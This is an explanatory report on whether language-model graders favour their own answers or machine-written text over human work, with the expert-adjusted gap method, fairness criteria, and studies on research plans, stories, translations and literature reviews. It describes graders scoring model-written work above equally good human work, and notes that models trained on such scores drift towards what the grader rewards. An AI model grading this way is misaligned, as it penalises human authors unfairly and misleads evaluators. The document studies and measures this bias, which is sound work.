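# Do automated graders favour some authors? Bias against human-written answers and towards particular models, and how to test for it

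## What does an automated grader do, and why might it matter who wrote the answer?

An automated grader is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that reads an answer to a question and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers also call it an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Automated graders mark work that has no simple answer key, such as essays, summaries, research plans and chatbot replies. Researchers check their grades against those of an expert grader, a person qualified in the subject.

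An answer's source is the person, model, or family of models from one developer that wrote it. Models write many of the answers that models grade, and these answers compete with those from other models or from people. A grader has a source bias if it scores equally good answers differently depending on their source. Collecting more grades from the same grader will not correct this bias, because it skews scores in the same direction each time.

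### How a model grades

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the simplest set-up as a single prompt. The prompt contains an instruction that explains the task, a rubric that describes what earns each score, and the question and answer to be graded. The rubric stays the same throughout a test, while the question and answer change with every item. The model returns a score, often with a few lines of justification.

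Some graders also receive a reference solution, which can greatly reduce errors on questions with a right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of using language models as graders, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and its solution was added to the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. So the wrong answers had misled GPT-4 even on problems it could solve.

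*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives an example of grading an open-ended question. The question is which part of their aircraft statisticians in the Second World War decided to reinforce. The rubric runs from 1, for an answer completely off the topic, to 10, for one with deep understanding. A short answer that only names the areas with the fewest bullet holes is right, but it earns about 3 because it leaves out the reasoning. A fuller answer earns a 9 or a 10 by explaining that the statisticians could only inspect planes that came back, and that planes hit in the apparently untouched areas had mostly not returned, so those were the areas to protect.

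In pointwise grading, the grader sees one answer at a time and scores it on the scale, so it might give the short answer a 3 and the full one a 9. In pairwise grading, it sees both answers together and either chooses the better one, which here would be the full answer, or declares a tie. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how good the winner is, because a poor answer can still win against a worse one.

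In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and sixty make 1,770. Pairwise grading is also of little use when there is only one answer to mark, as with a student's essay. Pointwise grading avoids both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the grading model changes.

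The order of the answers also affects a pairwise grader's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Tests for source bias need a similar control, because if the human answer always comes second and the grader favours whichever answer comes first, the result will look like a preference for models.

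### Why graders took over so much of the marking

People use automated graders to save money and time. Dev and colleagues paid administrative assistants $60 an hour to grade school essays. A batch of 47 took one person five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded a batch of that size in ten seconds for 19 cents, and its scores were slightly closer to those of expert graders. Only three assistants took part, none of them a writing specialist, and the figures leave out the work of collecting expert grades to check the grader against. But the differences in cost and time are both more than a thousandfold, too large for any plausible correction to close.

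Grading by human experts takes more time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of models on work tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Professionals in each occupation compared a model's work with that of a human professional. The grading was blind, meaning that nobody told the graders who had produced which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model's result was based on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. If the experts made every comparison separately, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours of skilled labour. OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader from its GPT-5 model, though it still recommends using human experts.

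The usual check on an automated grader's verdicts is agreement, meaning how often, or how closely, two graders give the same verdict on the same answers. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and the human graders, who were mostly graduate students, agreed on 85% of the pairs where neither called a tie, compared with 81% for two humans. The GDPval grader's agreement with human experts was 65.7%, slightly below the 70.8% agreement between experts.

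However, the average rate of agreement does not show which way the disagreements fall. A grader could match the experts on 85 of 100 pairs and favour the model's answer over the human's in all the other 15. The same problem affects scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares two types of automated grader, notes that high agreement can hide a consistent difference in the marks. Where experts are too scarce or expensive, some researchers instead use the majority verdict of reference judges, which are models unconnected with the answers being compared. This method would not detect a bias common to all models.

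### Where the source matters in practice

GDPval shows two of the main uses, comparing seven models from four developers with each other and with human professionals. Its best-known results are win rates, such as the 47.6% of work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that experts judged to be as good as the human's or better. If the GPT-5 grader had produced that figure, a bias towards OpenAI's models would lower Claude's ranking, and a bias towards machine-written work would make every model seem closer to "human level" than it was. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed least with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which they connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This is weak evidence, though, because strong work is harder for any grader to tell apart from a professional's.

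The question now has practical importance in science too. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) had four models score and rank 70 research proposals and compared the results with those of a human panel, to see whether models could assist reviewers or replace some of them. If a funding agency used a grader that prefers machine-written prose, applicants would soon learn to have a model write their applications.

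The same incentive would exist in schools. A grader biased against human-written answers would give a student who wrote an essay unaided a lower mark than a classmate who handed in an equally good one from a chatbot.

### Four things that look alike

Suppose a model writes the full answer about the aircraft and then grades it. Experts give the answer 7 points and the model gives it 9. The two extra points have at least four possible explanations, so they don't by themselves show favouritism.

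A grader may score all answers generously (leniency), or it may favour only its own answers (self-preference). It may also favour answers from its whole model family, including other models from the same developer (family preference). Or it may favour machine-written text over human-written text, without favouring its own in particular. Telling these apart requires checking how the same grader scores answers from other sources.

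| Explanation | The grader's own answers | Other models of its family | Rival developers' models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | too high | too high | too high | too high |
| Self-preference | too high | fair | fair | fair |
| Family preference | too high | too high | fair | fair |
| Preference for model-written text | too high | too high | too high | fair |

The four explanations can also be true together. Leniency affects comparisons the least, because a grader that adds two points to every answer doesn't change the ranking. Automated graders are not always lenient, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research in which models gave essays lower marks than people did.

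A small experiment in physics shows how the sorting works with real scores. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, took eight research projects. For each one, a human researcher and three models wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four scientists and two newer models then graded all 32 plans blind, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were these:

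| Who wrote the plan | Four scientists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (4o) | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4) | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek (V3) | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

Of the explanations considered here, only a preference for model-written text over human-written text remains. General leniency would have raised the scores of the human plans too, but the two grading models almost agree with the scientists on those and differ only on plans that a model wrote. Self-preference cannot be the cause, since neither grading model had written any of the plans. Family preference would lead the Claude grader to favour Claude's plans, but it put them last among the three models. Both graders also gave DeepSeek, which belongs to neither family, about 0.7 or 0.8 points more than the scientists did.

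The table cannot rule out an additional small family preference, because there were only eight plans from each source and scores within a source typically varied by about half a point. The plans were also far shorter than a real grant application. But the gap between human and machine authors is about 0.9 points for both graders, and the scientists' scores showed no such gap.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback to students, found that models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower. Leniency alone cannot explain both differences. The comparison cannot distinguish self-preference from a general preference for machine-written text, because the feedback that models scored higher was both machine-written and their own. However, using a different model as grader did not remove the bias, which points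 to something broader than self-preference. The paper suggests that graders reward text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for a language model to predict.

### Where the worry came from

Researchers raised this concern in their first months of using GPT-4 as a grader. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the model a task and criteria, had it write grading steps, and had it score texts by those steps. Its scores for news summaries agreed with human ratings more closely than those of any earlier automatic method they tested. To check whether it favoured machine-written text, they took pairs of summaries, one by a professional freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Human judges had already compared each pair, and the researchers sorted the pairs by the judges' verdicts.

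GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score than the human-written ones in every group, including the group where people had preferred the human writer. It scored the human-written summaries higher where people liked them more, but never above the GPT-3.5 summaries. The gaps were small, with all the averages charted between 3.75 and 4. The G-EVAL team was more concerned about how the scores might be used than about the size of the gap. If developers trained models on such scores, the models would learn to write what the grader scores highly and drift away from what readers want.

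Both models are long obsolete, and the paper calls the result preliminary. GPT-3.5 wrote all the machine summaries and GPT-4 graded them, so the result could equally reflect a preference for machine text in general or for text from the grader's own model family.

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference a few months later but could not determine whether the models showed it. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate, and an early version of Claude a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data.

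*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) has since repeated the finding about summaries on a much larger scale, using more than 94,000 automated verdicts to compare human-written summaries with machine-written ones. With one exception, the grading models favoured the machine's summary more as its wording overlapped less with the human's. A preference is a bias only if the preferred summaries are no better, and checking that requires a measure of their quality. The G-EVAL team had human verdicts for comparison, but the people who judged the summaries barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

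## When is a difference in scores a bias?

Suppose a grader gives model-written answers an average of 8 points out of 10 and human-written answers an average of 6. This raw gap of 2 points does not show that the grader is biased, because the models may have written better answers. A grader can also be biased when the averages are equal, if the human answers were better and it did not score them higher.

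The same is true of pass rates. In research on fairness in automated decisions, such as lending and hiring, "demographic parity" is the requirement that every group pass at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. It would forbid even a perfectly accurate system whenever one group has a larger share of qualified people. It would also let a system accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the percentages matched. For example, a grader that passed the best half of the model answers and a random half of the human ones would satisfy demographic parity.

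A test for source bias therefore needs answers from more than one source and a separate measure of their quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies of self-preference often had only one of the two. Some compared a grader's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers, so better work can look like favouritism. Others compared a grader's scores for its own answers with people's scores for the same answers, so a grader that is lenient towards all answers can seem to favour its own.

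### Subtracting the gap that experts see

The remedy is to measure the gap twice, once with the automated grader and once with experts, and subtract:

B = (G(model) − G(human)) − (E(model) − E(human))

G(model) and G(human) are the average scores that the automated grader gives to the model-written and human-written answers. E(model) and E(human) are the averages that experts give to the same answers, on the same scale and without knowing who wrote them. G(model) − G(human) is the raw gap, and E(model) − E(human) is the part of it that quality explains. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expert-adjusted gap, B, which estimates source bias. B is positive if the grader favours models and negative if it favours people. In the opening example, if experts gave the model-written answers an average of 7.5 and the human-written answers an average of 6, B would be 2 − 1.5, or half a point.

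The correction can shrink or widen a raw gap. In the physics experiment by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, the Claude grader scored DeepSeek's research plans 0.94 points above the human researchers' plans. The scientists also preferred DeepSeek's plans, by 0.22 points, so B is 0.72 and about a quarter of the raw gap reflected quality. The grader scored ChatGPT's plans 1.04 points above the human ones, but the scientists scored them 0.27 points below, so B is 1.31.

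The same four averages can be grouped by source:

B = (G(model) − E(model)) − (G(human) − E(human))

Each bracket now measures how much higher the grader scores one source than the experts do. Leniency adds the same amount to both brackets, so it drops out of B.

The formula works for any two sources, including two model families. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), GPT-5 graded work that people had produced with chatbots, such as a message to a recruiter, on a scale from 1 to 5. Work made with GPT models averaged 3.85 from GPT-5 and 3.52 from human raters, a difference of 0.33. Work made with Claude models averaged 3.56 and 3.40, a difference of about 0.15. B is therefore 0.18 points in favour of GPT-5's own family. If there were no real bias, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Because B combines four averages, each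 with its own error, detecting a small bias takes many graded answers.

### What the subtraction assumes

The formula treats the experts' scores as the true quality of the answers. If the experts share the grader's bias, perhaps because both are too easily impressed by polished prose, the subtraction hides the bias and B comes out near zero.

The measured bias also depends on who supplies the human scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. One automated grader's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not scoring at random and seem to have valued something else. A grader could therefore show a source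 bias against one panel and none against the other, so a value of B means little unless readers know who the experts were.

A less obvious assumption is that the grader uses the scale as the experts do. Suppose experts give model answers an average of 8 and human answers an average of 6. The grader has no source bias but spreads its scores less widely, so each one-point difference in the experts' scores becomes 0.8 points in the grader's. Its raw gap is then 1.6 points, and B is 1.6 − 2, or −0.4. The grader appears biased against models only because it understates every difference.

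Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, showed this effect with scores from a test of spoken English. They simulated a scoring program whose only information about the test-takers was their human scores with random noise added. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores, yet it underscored German speakers and overscored Japanese speakers by slightly more than 0.1 standard deviations, the level at which testing specialists start to worry.

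The program could not have been biased against German speakers, because it had no information about anyone's language. When the right score is uncertain, programs of this kind predict scores closer to the middle of the scale. German speakers had many top marks, so the program would have lowered their average from the human graders' 3.35 out of 4 to 3.16. Japanese speakers had a human average of 2.29, which the program would have raised. When the researchers selected responses so that every language group had the same mix of human scores, the differences almost disappeared.

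Most language-model graders work differently, but any grader that avoids the ends of the scale will have the same effect. Comparing answers that experts gave the same score guards against this, and can reverse a result. Loukina and colleagues found that a real scoring program gave German speakers lower scores than Spanish speakers overall, relative to their human scores, but higher scores when they compared speakers with equal human scores.

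Spiliopoulou and colleagues make this comparison with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. With E for the human score of an answer, their model is:

grader's score = α + δ + β × E + γ + λ + η + ε

Here α is a baseline common to all graders and δ is the leniency of this one. β is how much the grader's score rises when the human score rises by one point, so it corrects for a grader that understates differences. γ measures self-preference and applies only to answers the grader wrote. λ measures family preference and applies only to answers from other models in the grader's family. η allows for criteria, such as completeness or conciseness, that the grader marks more or less generously than people do, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. In one simulated case, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both an answer from the grader and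 one from another model, the grader gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.4. To study human-written answers, a researcher would replace γ and λ with a term for machine authorship.

Matching answers by expert score has a weakness, because experts make errors too. Suppose one source usually writes answers worth 8 points and another usually writes answers worth 5, and an expert gives 6.5 to one answer from each. The expert has probably underrated the answer from the stronger source and overrated the other. A grader that judged both correctly would give them different scores and appear biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that variation among human raters can inflate their estimates in this way. They averaged three people's scores for each answer, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

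Both problems are smallest when the experts find the sources about equally good. In the physics experiment, the scientists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the models' plans an average of 3.50. With so little difference in quality to understate or misjudge, neither problem can explain a gap of 0.9 points.

An expert-adjusted gap can also have causes other than authorship. If a grader overvalues length and models write longer answers, B will be positive even though authorship plays no part. This is just as unfair to a student who loses marks. But showing that a grader favours its own answers because they are its own requires ruling out other explanations. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with length as an additional term, and their estimates barely changed. Other possible causes, such as how predictable a text is to the grader, need separate tests.

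### Equal agreement, unequal treatment

Many graders give a verdict of pass or fail instead of a score. The equivalent check is to sort the answers by the experts' verdict and compare the grader's error rates for each source. Take an invented example with 100 human-written and 100 model-written answers, where experts pass 60 of each. The grader's verdicts are these:

| | Human-written | Model-written |
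|---|---|---|
| Good answers that the grader passes | 45 of 60 (75%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Bad answers that the grader passes | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All answers that the grader passes | 49 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Verdicts that match the experts' | 81 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 81% of the answers from each source, but its errors go mostly in opposite directions, which a check of agreement alone would miss. Of its 19 errors on each source, 15 of those on human-written answers are good answers that it fails, while 16 of those on model-written answers are bad answers that it passes. A good answer is five times as likely to fail if a person wrote it, and a bad one is four times as likely to pass if a model wrote it. Since the experts pass 60% of the answers from each source, the whole 24-percentage-point difference in the grader's pass rates counts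 as the expert-adjusted gap.

More refined measures of agreement do no better here. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two graders would reach by chance. This correction can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 grading models and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on one well-known benchmark. But in the invented example, kappa is 0.62 for the human answers and 0.58 for the model answers, and the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' is 0.64 and 0.61. These figures are too close together to suggest a gap of 24 points. They measure how many errors a grader makes, or how well its verdicts track the experts', and are almost unaffected by which source gains from the errors.

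A consistent grader can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that two graders in commercial use almost always repeated their verdicts on a second run, yet strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

Hardt and colleagues turned the comparison of error rates into two formal criteria. "Equal opportunity" requires that qualified candidates have the same chance of success whatever their group, so that people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one. "Equalized odds" requires this and also that unqualified candidates have the same chance of success. The grader in the example violates both. A grader that passed 95% of good answers from each source, but still passed 10% of bad human answers and 40% of bad model answers, would satisfy equal opportunity and go on favouring models, so a test for source bias should report both rates. (These are not the only criteria of fairness,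 and some of them conflict.)

Unequal error rates still do not prove bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses bail decisions to show that even if a court holds all defendants to the same standard of risk, error rates will generally differ between groups with different distributions of risk around that standard. The same can happen with answers. Suppose an unbiased grader never errs on clear cases but fails half of the good answers that are close to the pass mark. If 30 of the 60 good human answers are close to the mark and only 10 of the 60 good model answers are, the grader will pass 45 of the good human answers (75%) and 55 of the good model answers (92%), almost the same difference as in the table.

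Leniency can also distort comparisons of pass/fail verdicts, although it cancels out when average scores are compared. A grader that adds one point to every score will pass more bad answers from whichever source has more answers just below the pass mark. For both reasons, it is better to collect experts' scores than only their pass/fail verdicts, and to compare answers from the two sources that are equally far from the pass mark.

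### When the grader chooses between two answers

In pairwise grading there is no pass mark, but the same idea applies. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted equal opportunity to measure whether a grader favours its own answers. They consider pairs in which the grader, f, wrote one answer and something else wrote the other, and they number the two answers 0 and 1. Y is the number of the answer that people preferred, Y′ is the number of the answer that f preferred, and S is the number of the answer that f wrote. Their measure is:

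Bias = P₁ − P₀

Here P₁ is P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1), the probability that f prefers answer 1, given that f wrote it and people preferred it. P₀ is the same probability when f wrote answer 0 (S = 0). Both probabilities are conditional on Y = 1, so answer 1 is always the one people preferred. The measure is therefore how often the grader agrees with people when they preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they preferred the other one.

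Suppose people preferred the grader's answer in 50 pairs and the rival answer in another 50. The grader agrees with them in 45 of the first 50 and 30 of the second 50, so the bias is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3. A grader that always chose its own answer would score 1, and one that always chose the rival's would score −1. A score of zero means the grader agrees with people equally often in both cases. It doesn't show good judgement, since a grader that tossed a coin would also score zero. The measure also works for comparisons with human-written answers if S is the number of the model-written answer in each pair.

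Wataoka and colleagues chose equal opportunity because automated graders are meant to replace human ones, which makes human preference the natural standard. They note that the measure fails if the human verdicts are biased towards one source. Close cases can also distort it. If a strong model wins most of its comparisons clearly and loses only narrowly, even an impartial grader would agree with people more often about the wins, and the measure would come out positive. Further evidence is needed to show how much of a model's preference for its own answers is due to those answers being better.

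### Leniency is a separate matter

Dubois and colleagues separate leniency from source bias by estimating a grader effect (leniency), an author effect (quality) and an interaction between the two. Source bias is only the interaction, which is what a particular grader adds to a particular author's score beyond the other two effects.

There can be a grader effect even when two graders' marks correlate almost perfectly. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System for Handwritten University Exams*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mark a midterm exam in computer graphics at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, marked 20 of the papers without seeing Claude's marks. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97, but Claude gave an average of 12.13 marks out of 20 and AlGhamdi gave 11.45. This difference of 0.68 marks is very unlikely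 to be chance.

The correlation is so high because it measures only whether the marks rise and fall together. Adding 0.68, or even 5, to every paper's mark would leave it unchanged. The correlation is also slightly inflated because AlGhamdi first reviewed the larger disagreements and corrected apparent mistakes on both sides, changing 18 marks for individual parts of questions. Eight of these changes raised a human mark to match Claude's.

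Question-specific rubrics can sometimes remove this kind of leniency. AlGhamdi cites a study in which ChatGPT marked medical students' short answers about 0.4 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT a rubric for each question. Other studies in the same review found models stricter than human markers.

Leniency or strictness can also make a grader look worse than it is. In a simulation by Dubois and colleagues, automated graders consistently gave lower scores than human graders, and a standard measure of agreement fell below zero, the level expected from chance. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers adjusted the scores for each grader's average strictness, because the graders had disagreed mostly about how high to mark and much less about which answers were better.

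The exam study is not evidence of source bias, because students wrote every paper. To test for it, AlGhamdi would have had to mix in papers written by a model and mark those blind as well. If Claude had also given the model's papers 0.68 marks more than AlGhamdi did, the expert-adjusted gap would be zero, and Claude would have been equally lenient to both groups. If it had given them 2 marks more, the gap would be 1.32 marks in favour of the model, and the correlation might still have been close to 0.97.

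## Do automated graders score human-written answers lower than experts do?

Automated graders mostly do not score human-written answers lower than experts do. In the physics experiment, they gave human-written plans almost the same marks as the scientists did. A language model that graded short stories gave human writers much higher marks than readers did. But in both studies, the automated graders favoured model-written work more than people did, so human authors still lose out when they compete with a model. The loss is large for some kinds of text and close to zero for others.

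### Research plans that scientists rated equally

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the easiest to interpret because the scientists rated the human and model plans about equally. Averaged over the three models, the expert-adjusted gap is about 0.89 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.95 for ChatGPT Pro 5.5, nearly a quarter of the scoring range.

The averages hide disagreements on individual projects. The scientists scored the human plan above the average of the three model plans in five of the eight projects, but both graders scored the model plans higher in all eight.

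The scientists' averages were equal because a few weak human plans offset several strong ones. The weakest, on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report that the models' lead over the human shrank as the human plan improved, with a correlation of −0.95. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the lead is calculated by subtracting the human's score from the models'.

The bias varied across the rubric's four aspects. In the table, the first three columns of figures show the average for the model plans minus the average for the human plans. The last two show what is left after subtracting the scientists' difference, apart from small rounding errors.

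| Aspect of the plan | Scientists | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | Adjusted gap, Claude | Adjusted gap, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

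After subtracting the scientists' gap between model and human plans from the graders' gap, the bias is smallest on feasibility. Liu and colleagues describe it as weakest on methods, where the graders' raw gap is fairly small. But the scientists scored the humans' methods about a quarter of a point higher than the models', so the bias on methods is close to the overall average. Feasibility was also the aspect on which the scientists and both graders gave the models' plans their lowest scores, partly because of unrealistic timelines. On clarity, the graders gave the models' plans between 4.75 and 5, so the top of the scale may have limited the gap. With eight human plans, the differences between aspects are only suggestive.

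The researchers ran two more graders. In the main runs, each grader scored the plans and guessed who wrote them in a single pass, so thinking about authorship could have affected the scores. To avoid this, the researchers had Codex 5.5 Pro, another OpenAI system, score everything before guessing. It still gave the model plans 4.51 and the human plans 3.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, gave them 4.24 and 3.72. The paper describes all four graders as favouring model plans by roughly a point, but Sonnet's gap is only about half a point.

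The strongest graders could still tell who wrote the plans after the names were removed. Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and Codex each identified the source of all 32 plans correctly. The scientists recognised 79% of the model plans and 72% of the human ones. The paper's abstract attributes the perfect score to the human reviewers, but its detailed results show that it belongs to the models. Sonnet recognised every human plan but only 67% of the model plans. It was the worst of the four models at recognising model text and the least biased towards it, but one model is too few to show that the two are connected.

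There are reasons to be cautious about the scientists' marks. All four scientists co-wrote the paper, and they often disagreed with one another. They also recognised most of the human plans, so sympathy for fellow researchers could have raised their marks for these, which would inflate the adjusted gap. To remove obvious signs of authorship, the researchers had ChatGPT correct typing and grammatical errors in the human plans, with minimal changes to the content. This probably made the gap smaller, because it removed mistakes that might have lowered the plans' marks.

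### Short stories and the top of the scale

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used many more texts but a weaker human standard. They collected 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 20 stories from each of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 volunteers, who ranged from professors to people with no academic background, rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The automated grader, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same stories on the same qualities, with a separate prompt for each quality so that one score would not influence the next.

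The readers saw little difference between the two sets. They rated the model stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and on the other nine qualities any difference could be chance. The grader rated the model stories significantly higher on all 11. These are the average scores out of 5, with the expert-adjusted gap calculated from them:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: model stories | Adjusted gap |
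|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.45 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.23 |
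| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the grader is strongly biased towards model-written stories, but the adjusted gaps are more modest, averaging about a quarter of a point. For overall creativity the gap is practically zero, since readers preferred the model stories by 0.11 points and the grader by 0.10. Only the grader's preference is statistically significant, and only because its scores hardly vary.

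The adjusted figures are too low in places because the grader could not score above 5. For creativity, it gave every model story a 5 and human stories an average of 4.90, so the gap could not have been larger than 0.10 however much it preferred the model stories. Leniency normally cancels out of the expert-adjusted gap, but not when it pushes one source's scores to the maximum. The negative gap on elaboration has the same cause, so it is not evidence of a preference for human writing.

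Most of the remaining gaps are also uncertain. Judging by the paper's standard errors, each could be off by about 0.3 points in either direction by chance, and the usefulness gap by about 0.5. The gaps for novelty, flexibility and fluency are clearly above zero, and the authenticity gap is narrowly above it. The study therefore provides evidence of bias on some qualities but cannot measure it on others. A grader that used the middle of the scale would have given a better test.

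The human and model authors worked from different story ideas, so the two sets of stories were not perfectly matched. Each story received only about two reader ratings on average, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. They could read the stories in English or Italian, but Google's Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian. Readers who chose Italian therefore judged the human stories in a model's wording, which could have hidden differences in style.

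The paper calls the bias "self-preference", but Llama wrote none of the stories, so this report calls it a preference for model-written text.

Among the human stories alone, the grader's rankings still matched readers' rankings poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had few ratings, so the readers' averages are noisy, which lowers all three figures.

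### When people prefer the human's work

If people rate two sources equally, a grader can only err by scoring one higher than the other. Literary translation is a harder test because readers prefer one source, and the grader can score the other higher.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with new ones by a team of AI agents. Fifteen avid readers took part, two for each book. They first read about 8,000 words in both versions, without knowing which was the machine's, and said which they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words.

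Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages, or 68%. They also chose it in 19 of the 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, but that margin could easily be chance. To explain their choices, they marked 108 words in every thousand of the human translations as good and 43 as poor, compared with 69 and 101 in the machine translations. One reader picked out a machine-translated line from a Polish novel, "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", which the human translator had rendered as "your legs won't do what they're told to".

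The researchers then scored the passages with three automatic methods. LiTransProQA uses a language model, here Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions about the quality of a literary translation. MetricX-QE and COMETKiwi are smaller neural networks made for scoring translations. All three gave the machine translations better average scores than the human ones. LiTransProQA's averages were 0.996 for the machine translations and 0.920 for the human ones. Across individual passages, the scores had a weak negative correlation with the readers' preferences, so picking the better-scored translation would have matched those preferences slightly less often than chance.

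The LiTransProQA result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the AI agents had used a modified version of that method to check their drafts and had revised passages that failed. High scores from it were therefore almost guaranteed. The other two methods also favoured the machine, and this objection does not apply to them.

A second objection to all three is that the automatic methods are built largely to check a translation's accuracy and fluency, while the readers judged how the English read as a novel. A translator who rewrites a sentence for its rhythm might lose marks for accuracy but please the reader. So the disagreement may come partly from different standards for a good translation, and only partly from who wrote it.

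Readers also often disagreed with each other. The two readers of each book agreed on 64% of passages, and chose the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. For one novel, readers preferred the machine's version in 88% of comparisons. In a small follow-up with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 comparisons, which suggests that the machine did unusually well in English.

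*LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a more extreme reversal with a language model as the grader. It compares drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the existing research on a topic, and rates their authors on the Elo scale used in chess. Human experts ranked the human-written drafts first, but the grader, a Qwen model, rated human authors at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490 for overall usefulness.

Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 2,180-point lead would mean about 280,000 to one. No study could measure odds like that, so the ratings are better read as a sign that the grader hardly ever preferred a human draft to one by GPT-5.2.

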